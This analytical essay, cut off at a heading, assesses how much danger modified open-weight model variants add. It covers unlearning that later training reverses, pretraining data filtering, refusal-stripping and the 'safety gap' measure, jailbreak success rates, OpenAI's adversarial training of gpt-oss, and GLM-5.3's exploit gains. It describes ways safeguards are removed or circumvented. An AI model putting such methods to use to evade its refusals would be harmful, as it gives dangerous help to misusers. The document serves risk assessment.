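*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning on facts about fictitious authors, so the researchers could use a model that had never seen those facts as a proper control. They examined internal activity in 398 unlearned models and found that 85% gave more access to the supposedly forgotten facts than the control did. To separate revived knowledge from fresh learning, they also put the control through the same retraining as a sample of the unlearned models. Models with more internal access recovered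 faster, although the measure could not predict which facts would return. When the researchers trained models to score well on this measure, the knowledge was better hidden, but the models then recovered more of it.

Forgotten knowledge sometimes comes back after training that contains none of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless examples could restore forgotten content if their sentences had the same form as the forgotten ones. Examples on the same topic did less. But *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on irrelevant examples did not bring the knowledge back, though training aimed at biology could also revive knowledge of hacking. What counts as irrelevant probably depends on how the unlearning method hid the knowledge.

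A model's failure to regain a capability after retraining can also mislead. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a modest amount of retraining on models that had unlearned biology and hacking material. Two models that were otherwise mostly intact regained 27 and 30 percentage points. Models with broader damage regained little because they no longer worked properly in general, and had lost the dangerous knowledge along with their other abilities.

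Some unlearning methods may do better. After a model unlearned five topics with the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), retraining it on two of them for 1,000 steps produced only 9 correct answers out of 60 on the other three. Unlearning may therefore sometimes remove knowledge, but a developer who relies on it needs to show that this sort of retraining doesn't restore the knowledge in a model that still works.

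### Knowledge that the model never learned

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model's weights is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). For some of the models, they first filtered out documents about hazardous biology. The stricter of their filters removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about the removed material and about as well on everything else.

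The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on some 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo the safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid a safeguard that scrambled the internal activity of an unfiltered model. That model already had the knowledge and only needed the safeguard removed, while the filtered models would have had to learn it.

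O'Brien and colleagues ask whether 10,000 training steps is enough and admit that it isn't many, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands more. They expect a shortage of good training material to be the greater obstacle. They drew their own material from a set of relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology. That set and its accompanying tests cost their makers over $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. The models were also small and weak by current standards, and most of the tests were multiple-choice, so the results may not carry over to leading models.

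Filtering also did not stop models from using a relevant passage in the prompt to answer questions they would otherwise have got wrong. Adding the scrambling safeguard prevented this, but nothing the researchers tried withstood further training combined with a passage in the prompt. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore do much of what an unfiltered one can. This matters less when the information is easy to find, because a person can then read it without a model. The model would help most with passages that its user could find but not understand.

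Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on habits. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text did not reliably protect models against later training, and they suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to produce abuse or try to comply with a harmful request. The halved biology datasets of gpt-oss also suggest that not every filter works.

### Why an ignorant original makes for a worse variant

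Three original models could all score zero on the same questions about dangerous biology for different reasons. One refuses to answer, one has had the knowledge suppressed by unlearning, and one never learned it because its training data was filtered. If somebody makes a variant of each and all three variants score 80%, the variants are equally hazardous, but they don't add the same amount of danger to what the originals already posed. Anyone with the refusing model already had the knowledge and needed only a way past the refusals. Much the same is true of the unlearned model if a little retraining restores the knowledge. But whoever made the variant of the filtered model had to find the knowledge and add it, and people who had only the original could not get it without doing that work themselves.

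A variant that restores missing knowledge adds more danger when the developer has kept that knowledge out of the original more thoroughly. In the earlier invented example, a refusal-stripped variant of an open model made no difference to the ten experts, whose probability of misuse was 0.9 either way. Suppose instead that the original never learned the subject, only a few of the experts could gather the material to teach it, and the ten experts' probability of misuse with the original alone is 0.2. A variant with the knowledge restored raises that probability to 0.9 and adds seven expert misusers. At 100 units of harm each, they add 700 units, more than the 540 that the refusal-stripped variant added through everyone else.

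Filtering still helps, because it removes those 700 units until someone makes the variant. But a developer who has filtered well can't dismiss later variants by saying that the original could already do everything they can.

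## Removing refusals: the same knowledge, given more often

A refusal-stripped variant, such as the copy of gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues made to answer unsafe prompts, is supposed to know the same things as its original. If so, any added danger must come from sharing that knowledge more often. What a user can get from a model depends on whether it answers and whether the answer is right. A pharmacist, for example, can help a poisoner only if he is willing to discuss poisons and is right about them.

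### Measuring the safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) set out to measure "effective dangerous capabilities", a model's capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The most direct test would be to ask the model realistic dangerous questions and have experts grade the answers. The researchers know of no such test, and publishing one would be a security risk, so they separately measure the model's dangerous knowledge and how often it complies with harmful requests.

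For accuracy they use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless in themselves. One asks which state of matter mustard gas is in at room temperature. The researchers look at which of the four options the model rates as most probable, so a refusal can't lower the score. For compliance they had one AI model generate harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and used a second to discard any that it classed as safe. That left 1,111 requests, and a third model judged whether each response complied. Then they multiply:

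**effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate**

**safety gap = effective dangerous capability after removing refusals − effective dangerous capability before**

In an invented example, the original model has an accuracy of 0.70 and answers 5% of harmful requests, so its score is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. After its refusals are stripped, the variant has an accuracy of 0.68 and answers 95% of the requests, so its score is 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.611. The variant is slightly less accurate than the original but scores about 18 times as high.

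Dombrowski and colleagues applied the measure to two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, which range from half a billion to 405 billion weights. They removed refusals by fine-tuning and by editing the weights directly. Some of their biology results for the fine-tuned variants are below, with the original model's figure first in each pair.

| Model (billions of weights) | Accuracy | Compliance rate | Effective dangerous capability | Safety gap |
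|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama, 8 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama, 405 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, 0.5 | 0.51 → 0.45 | 0.74 → 0.51 | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, 1.5 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.03 |
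| Qwen, 32 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.20 → 0.95 | 0.16 → 0.78 | 0.62 |

The accuracy column is the best evidence that these variants gained no knowledge. Under both deliberate methods, biology accuracy changed by at most two percentage points, except in the smallest Qwen model, where it fell by six. The variants differ from the original models almost entirely in how often they answer.

The researchers' main finding is that the gap widens as models grow. With refusals in place, most of the Llama models score close to zero whatever their size, because the larger ones have more knowledge but still refuse. With refusals removed, the score rises with size. A developer who tests models only with refusals in place could therefore release increasingly knowledgeable models and get the same reassuring score each time.

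That summary simplifies the pattern. The 70-billion-weight Llama models refuse less than their relatives, and one of them answered 39% of the biology requests as released. The small Qwen originals answer most harmful requests, but the large ones refuse most of them. The "before" score therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.16 between the 1.5-billion and 32-billion models, while the "after" score rises from 0.53 to 0.78. More than half of the widening gap in Qwen comes from the larger originals refusing more, and the rest comes from more dangerous variants.

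Greater knowledge also explains only part of the rise in scores across the Llama variants. Fine-tuning removed refusals more completely from the largest model than from the smallest. If the smallest variant had answered 80% of requests, as the largest did, it would have scored 0.46 instead of 0.33, and the gap between them would have shrunk by over a third. Larger models do produce more capable variants, but these scores exaggerate how fast the danger grows with size. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that two model families are few to generalise from.

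They also tested whether fine-tuning can remove refusals unintentionally. They fine-tuned the same models only on safe responses, many of which were refusals. The 8-billion-weight Llama had answered almost none of the biology requests before, but it answered 86% of them after the longer of two such runs. A company that adapts a model for its own customers could therefore publish a refusal-stripped variant by accident.

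### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the two rates to get the share of requests a model answers correctly assumes that the model is as likely to be right about the questions it answers as about those it refuses. There is no particular reason to expect this. Refusal training might suppress the answers the model knows best, or the model might mainly answer vague requests, where there is little to get wrong.

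The assumption hardly matters in the invented example. The original answers only 5% of requests, so it can answer no more than 5% correctly. The variant refuses only 5%, so its share of correct answers must be between 0.63 and 0.68, and the gap is large on any assumption. But for a model that answers about half or three-quarters of requests, the result depends heavily on the assumption. By the same reasoning, the gap for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model in the table could be anywhere between −0.21 and 0.25, so we can't tell from the reported 0.03 whether stripping made the model more useful or less.

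Even those limits depend on the assumption that accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions carries over to dangerous open-ended ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that, if models are worse at the dangerous questions, their measure overestimates what a user could get. Their set of harmful requests has no answer key, so fluent but wrong instructions would count as compliance.

Guessing also inflates the scores. A model with no relevant knowledge that picks at random from four options gets 25% right, so if it never refuses, it would score 0.25 on a measure of dangerous capability. The usual correction is to subtract 0.25 and divide by 0.75, which gives the share of questions the model can answer without guessing, assuming it guesses evenly at the others. In the invented example, this reduces the variant's score from 0.646 to about 0.54. The correction also changes comparisons between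 models. On the hacking questions, the largest Llama got 62% right and the smallest 36%, which is less than twice as many. After the correction, the figures are about 49% and 15%, which is more than three times as many.

For judging variants, the published method's most serious weakness is its "before" figure, which comes from plain requests and so describes a user who gives up at the first refusal. Suppose rewording a refused request gets the original model in the invented example to answer 60% of the time instead of 5%. Its score is then 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, and the gap shrinks from 0.611 to 0.226. For a persistent user, the published method would overstate what changing the weights adds by a factor of about 2.7.

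How well rewording a request works depends on the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of one recent open-weight model 64% to 100% of the time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a running record of safety tests, puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with biological weapons from Google's closed-weight Gemini 4 Neon at 6.2%. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that a reliable jailbreak cost under $300 for two of four leading closed models, while the safeguards of the other two held. Some newer measures of refusal account for this, such as the index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which includes a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. That would be a fairer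 starting point for calculating a safety gap.

A reworded request may also get a worse answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that public jailbreaks often reduced the relevant detail in that model's responses. A jailbreak also has to work again on each new request. The true increase from stripping therefore lies between the gap for a user who never rewords anything and the gap for one who rewords expertly with no lost detail or extra effort. This is one reason to estimate the added hazard separately for each group of users, since the novice's gain is closer to the published figure and the expert may gain almost nothing.

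### When the variant gives worse answers

Removing refusals can damage a model. To see how much, Dombrowski and colleagues asked the original models and their variants 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model rate the answers. Fine-tuning to remove refusals typically lowered scores by 10 to 30 percentage points. The 8-billion-weight Llama's score fell from 93% to 70%. Scores fell less for larger models, and the 405-billion-weight Llama lost only five points. Editing the weights directly changed no Llama model's score by more than two points.

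The multiple-choice test showed none of this damage. The 8-billion-weight Llama scored 0.73 in biology both before and after fine-tuning, presumably because choosing a letter doesn't require a model to compose a coherent answer. Anyone comparing a variant with its original only on multiple-choice scores could conclude that fine-tuning hadn't damaged the model.

Whether the loss matters to someone with harmful aims depends on how much the original refused. A rough check is to multiply the score by the trivia rating as a third factor. The fine-tuned 8-billion-weight Llama then drops from 0.53 to 0.37, still far above the score of the original, which answered nothing. The 1.5-billion-weight Qwen already answered three-quarters of harmful requests. It scores 0.44 as released and 0.37 after fine-tuning, so removing its few refusals made it less useful. The smallest Qwen got worse on every measure.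 It knew less, wrote worse answers, and complied less often, although the training was meant to make it comply more. The direct edit didn't work on that model at all.

Trivia is a lenient test, since most answers are a name or a title. Dangerous tasks tend to be longer, and one early mistake in a laboratory procedure or a piece of software can spoil everything after it. The loss in performance on such tasks may be greater than the trivia scores suggest, though Dombrowski and colleagues did not test this.

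However, a damaged variant doesn't make the world safer, because people can still use the original for everything it will answer and turn to the variant only for what the original refuses. A variant that performs worse overall can therefore still add some hazard if it does better on the refused requests. It could reduce the hazard only if people relied on it when the original would have served them better, perhaps because they found the variant first and assumed that "uncensored" meant more capable.

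### An original that hardly refuses

If the original model already answers nearly everything, stripping its refusals adds almost nothing. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, comes close to this for some kinds of request. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was set in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it.

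CAISI gave a milder-sounding verdict, calling GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". This is partly because the verdict also covers hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or document take over a model working for somebody else. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, but that protects the model's user and doesn't limit what the user can ask for.

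How often GLM-5.2 refused CAISI's requests depended on how CAISI phrased them. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The model never refused, though it could take up to 300 turns on each task. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious.

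This probably explains most of the disagreement over hacking, if SaferAI's tasks were more like the exploit tasks than like the openly malicious requests. The biology results are harder to reconcile. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions far more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models, so it can't have answered all of them fully. SaferAI may have asked questions that sounded more innocent. Either way, GLM-5.2's compliance rate depends on the requests, so a safety gap calculated from one set of requests could be several times larger than one calculated from another.

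CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on, as the public would encounter them, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines without filters, as someone who had downloaded it might. The comparison fairly reflects what users of each model face, but it doesn't show that the American models' weights alone would refuse so much more than GLM-5.2.

A stripped copy of GLM-5.2 should score about the same as the released model on building exploits, because the released model already attempts every task. The user is limited by the model's ability. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available points on ExploitBench, the full set from which those ten tasks came, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, both with their outer safeguards off. A stripped copy would answer more openly malicious requests, but an attacker can often get the same help from the released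 model by not mentioning the malicious purpose. Stripping should add more in biology. These predictions are inferred from how often the released model refuses, since CAISI tested no stripped version.

Some people who need a model that won't refuse can therefore use an original model. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an attacker after a leading commercial model refused to help.

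A small safety gap therefore doesn't show that a model is safe. If the original in the invented example had answered 95% of harmful requests, it would have scored 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, slightly more than the stripped variant's 0.646, and there would have been no gap. A model that never learned the dangerous material would also have almost no gap. The gap only estimates what a variant would add for a user who gives up after the first refusal. A developer deciding whether to release the original needs the score with refusals removed, which is about 0.65 in the invented example however often the released model refuses.

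## Further training that makes a model more able

Stripping the refusals from a model gives a person, at best, everything the original could already do. Further training can produce a variant that succeeds at tasks the original fails even when it doesn't refuse, which gives people something they couldn't get from the original. Higher scores don't prove that this has happened, because training can also make a model do reliably what it previously managed once in a hundred attempts.

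### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how far such training could take it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, and who could run large-scale reinforcement learning and collect specialised training material. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate the attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own most effective training methods, which few real attackers would have. OpenAI published the study in August 2025, and it later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

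The researchers first got the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing. They then trained one variant further in biology and another in hacking. They also trained the biology variant to look things up with a web browser.

Four main tests measured the model's ability in biology. The first required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The second covered tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. In the third, ProtocolQA, the model had to find errors in laboratory protocols. In the fourth, TroubleshootingBench, it had to work out what had gone wrong in an experiment. For this test, scientists with doctorates wrote out protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online.

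The main comparison was with o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The biology variant beat o3 by one point on the tacit knowledge test and did worse on the other three tests. It outscored human experts on the long written questions, where they scored only about 20%, but scored below them at finding errors in protocols. On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

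The hacking variant of gpt-oss did little better than the original. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, on professional-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden string of text. No version of gpt-oss beat o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

All these scores are for models from 2025. Several later models are far better at hacking, so the results can't show what a current model could do after further training to make it more capable.

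### Permission, tools and skill

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the removal of refusals and the browser. The original model scored zero on the long written questions because it refused them, so much of the rise on that test came from the model no longer refusing. The other three tests contain mostly harmless questions that the original already answered, so the gains there had to come from the browser or better skill.

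A browser gives a model information that isn't in its weights. Anyone who downloads the original can connect it to a browser too, and gpt-oss had learned to use one before its release. The extra training improved its ability to search, which is different from learning virology. The study does not report how much biological skill the training added by itself, but that amount is smaller than the gap between the original's score and the variant's.

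The hacking experiment separates the causes better. The original model never refused a hacking exercise. The variant didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Better skill was therefore the only likely source of a higher score, and the score hardly changed. Most failures had little to do with hacking itself. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up too soon on approaches that were working. The researchers tried several other ways to raise its performance, but none added more than four percentage points.

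Wallace and colleagues think their further training added little partly because the developer had already trained gpt-oss thoroughly. But their hacking variant trained on only 264 exercises, none of which involved a previously unknown flaw in real software, and it had fairly basic tools. They acknowledge that they may have missed the model's full potential for these reasons. The experiment measured only what one skilled team gained from a small set of exercises, so outsiders might add more with a larger one.

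OpenAI halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but this made little difference. Once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut. Wallace and colleagues therefore suggest that attackers may not gain much in the short term by training gpt-oss on more biology texts, but they concede that restoring the filtered documents might help more than reinforcement learning did.

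Halving is a weak test of filtering because the model would still see nearly every common fact at least once. If ten documents contain the same fact and each has an even chance of being dropped, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 1,024. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the hazardous documents, and their filtered models lacked the knowledge.

### An uneven comparison with other open models

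OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add to what people could already download, so Wallace and colleagues compared it with three leading open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The biology variant of gpt-oss was generally the strongest, but seldom by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on protocol errors and indistinguishable from all three on the long written questions. It was clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench, where the released gpt-oss was also clearly ahead. The researchers concluded that the release might add a little to biological capabilities without significantly advancing them.

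The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible but tested the other models without such training. When those models refused, the researchers used jailbreaks, and they also included a commercial research tool apparently built on DeepSeek's model with a browser. Even so, they underestimated what a determined attacker could get from a rival model.

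This error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. If somebody had spent a million dollars training Kimi K2 for biology, gpt-oss's small lead might have disappeared. The error therefore doesn't undermine OpenAI's claim that the release added little. It matters more for estimating the total danger from open models in 2025, which depends on the most dangerous variant of any of them.

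The comparison with o3 has a different problem. For biology, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent the most that an outsider could get from the public model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. Most outsiders would get less, so a gpt-oss variant could score below this version of o3 and still be more useful to them than anything they already had.

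### What METR reviewed and what it was not asked

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before the release and published its account in October 2025. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, though METR's table adds up to eight. The reviewers could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. They had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the finished study and an earlier draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

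Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. o3 had already passed the expert score on OpenAI's other three biology tests, so only ProtocolQA could still show that a model was below experts. An early version of the test had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected it, retested all the models and added training material closer to what the test measures.

METR was less satisfied with the danger thresholds. It had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain why it chose them. Readers can see that the variant scored below o3 on most tests, but can't check how close either model came to those thresholds.

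METR was not asked to judge whether gpt-oss would pose a risk if someone with more resources than the attacker in OpenAI's threat model made it more capable, deliberately or by accident. In a footnote, METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining of gpt-oss and then publishes the weights.

This omission matters a lot when estimating the hazard from variants. OpenAI's attacker needs money, technical skill and the intention to do harm, and very few people have all three. In METR's example, the start-up supplies the money and skill for a legitimate purpose, such as developing drugs, and the person who misuses the resulting model needs only to find it and run it. Even if OpenAI is right that hardly any attacker would train gpt-oss this way, it could still underestimate how many could obtain a model trained this way.

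### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Z.ai published a similar result in hacking, though it was retraining its own model. Its *GLM-5.3* model card says that the model has the same "base model" as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. "Base model" here probably means the pretrained model, in which case GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were each developed from it separately. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.ai fine-tuned GLM-5.2 itself, which would make GLM-5.3 a capability-trained variant of it. Either way, by Z.ai's account, both models share the same pretraining.

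Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for completing tasks in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces than before. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained it to find security flaws through practice. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai did not aim for such a large improvement in exploiting those flaws, and the company says the model's hacking ability developed faster than it expected.

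The first four rows below give Z.ai's own figures. The last row comes from Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, as reported in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026).

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw in a program | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, with credit for partial progress | 24.4% | 54.4% |
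| ExploitGym, two hours | Use a known flaw to run code on a protected computer and read a secret | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | The same | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |
| Anthropic's binary exploitation test | Take full control of how an open-source program runs | 0% | 4% |

The difference is small for triggering a flaw, which means giving the program an input that makes it fail in a detectable way. The difference is much larger for using a flaw to attack, which takes many more steps to turn that failure into control of the machine. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), ExploitBench divides the process into 16 achievements in five tiers. On ExploitGym, the model also has to get past real security measures around the flawed program, according to the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench*.

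The rise from zero on Anthropic's 100-task test could easily be luck if each model attempted each task only once. If the two models were equally able and had four successes between them, all four would be GLM-5.3's about one time in 16. Vonk reports that Anthropic instead interprets the rise as a threshold crossed. ExploitGym is stronger evidence because it has far more tasks. However, the model card describes the test conditions for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so part of that gap may come from a different set-up.

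Independent tests on ExploitBench also suggest that GLM-5.3 is more capable than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points in CAISI's July test, and Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 earned 61.1% in CAISI's September test. Even if CAISI changed its scoring between the tests, that probably wouldn't explain the whole gap.

GLM-5.3 also moved well ahead of Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, on ExploitBench. Z.ai reports scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, although the two tie on a general index of nine tests. The comparison OpenAI made for gpt-oss would therefore come out differently for GLM-5.3, because its release added to the hacking ability that people could download.

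### Latent or new?

The shared pretraining suggests that GLM-5.2 already had much of what an exploit requires. Any model trained on vast amounts of code and technical writing will have encountered descriptions of memory errors and ways to exploit them. This kind of reinforcement learning also gives the model only a pass or fail for each attempt, not a correct solution. Each result carries at most one bit of information, which is too little to describe an unfamiliar attack.

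The training can also reward a model only when it succeeds, which is why it worked poorly for mathematics on Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. GLM-5.3 must therefore have succeeded at some of its practice tasks fairly early.

But those may not have been the hard ones. A model might start by triggering flaws, get better at that, then begin to read protected memory, and reach a complete attack only late in training. Its first version might never have produced that attack in any realistic number of attempts. At one bit per attempt, a million attempts could also supply up to a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. By comparison, the program that brought out most of a pretrained model's school mathematics in the study by Vergara-Browne and colleagues was 545 bytes. Z.ai also added undisclosed training data about security flaws, which may have taught the model some techniques directly.

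Much of the gain may come from skills that aren't specific to security. GLM-5.3 also rose from 46.2% to 66.9% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and Z.ai designed its coding training to resemble long projects instead of tidy puzzles. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, it was usually because it managed its time badly or gave up early. A model trained to persist through long projects would make fewer of these mistakes and get further with the knowledge of exploits it already had.

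GLM-5.2 solved 29 ExploitGym tasks, and 39 when given three times as long, while GLM-5.3 solved 105 in the shorter time. This is weak evidence against the idea that GLM-5.2 already had the ability and just needed more time. However, each result comes from a single run per task, and a model that has started badly may do better with a fresh attempt than with four more hours. A better test would give GLM-5.2 hundreds of separate attempts at the tasks that only GLM-5.3 solved.

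### Whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills

Researchers have used that sort of test to study reinforcement learning in general. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and an over 99% chance in 500. Running many attempts can therefore distinguish a model that rarely solves the problem from one that can't solve it at all.

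In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions of them trained further with reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained versions did better in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With many attempts, the pretrained models caught up and often overtook them. Given enough attempts, a pretrained model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. The researchers concluded that the training made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

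The pretrained models could overtake the trained ones because training also narrows the range of solutions a model tries. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the first to 80% and lowers the second to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 40%. But given 500 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model will probably solve both, while the trained one can solve only the first.

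Wen, Liu and colleagues disputed the measurement the same year in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. The answer to a competition mathematics problem is often a short number, which a model may reach through faulty reasoning if it has hundreds of attempts. When they counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts. The objection is weaker for exploits, because a model is very unlikely to take over a computer by guessing.

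Others argued that the training had been too short or had used the wrong tasks. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps. It solved some problems that the starting model never solved in any number of attempts. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, but on some mathematics tests the range of solvable problems didn't grow.

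*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, looks at whether a model can learn to combine skills. They taught a model a set of operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. The model then applied longer sequences that it had not practised. Fine-tuning on correct two-step solutions did not produce this result. Whether combining old skills counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but the distinction hardly matters for hacking. An attack is largely a sequence of known steps, and a person who knows each step but can't connect them can't carry it out.

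*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* offered a way to reconcile these results in December 2025. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue built small models and controlled all of their pretraining, so they knew what each model had seen. They report that reinforcement learning extended what a model could do when the practice tasks were just beyond its existing ability, but added little when the tasks were already easy or far too hard.

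The most likely explanation seems to be that GLM-5.3 gained the component skills in pretraining and learned to combine them in later training. These experiments can't settle the question, because they used mostly short problems and models far smaller than GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion weights. But they make it hard to argue that an ability must have been in the original model just because the variant learned it through reinforcement learning.

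### Why reliability matters on either view

Even if Yue and colleagues are right that the training only makes rare successes common, the variant can still be much more dangerous, because an attack usually needs several steps to succeed in a row. If a model completes each of five steps half the time, it completes all five about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes all five about 59% of the time, roughly 19 times as often, without having learned any new step.

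Repeated attempts can make up for low reliability, but they take time and attention. Vonk describes a session in which a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack, with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and about $20 of computing at Z.ai's prices. If every attempt required the same amount of each and half succeeded, a working attack would cost about $40 and take 40 minutes of attention on average. If one in a thousand succeeded, it would cost about $20,000 and take 333 hours. A government agency might accept that, but most criminals would look for an easier target.

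Failed attempts can also give an attacker away. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking exercises. They think a well-resourced attacker searching public code in private could make that many tries, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

In biology, the difficulty is more in recognising a success. A program can test whether software exploits work and discard the failures, so one good result in a thousand is still usable. Nobody can check a thousand laboratory protocols that way. A specialist might rule out most of the wrong ones by reading them, but a novice would not know which to try. A variant that is usually right would therefore help the novice far more than an original that is occasionally right, even if the correct answer was always among the original's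 responses.

The cost of the training also matters, whichever side of the dispute is right. An ability that appears after a few million dollars of extra training may still count as latent, because developing a leading model from scratch costs far more. But people without that much money can't use the ability until someone else pays for the training and publishes the result. Few of the ten experts in the earlier invented example could afford the training, so publishing a capability-trained variant could raise even their probability of misuse.

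## Harmful tendencies that modification can introduce

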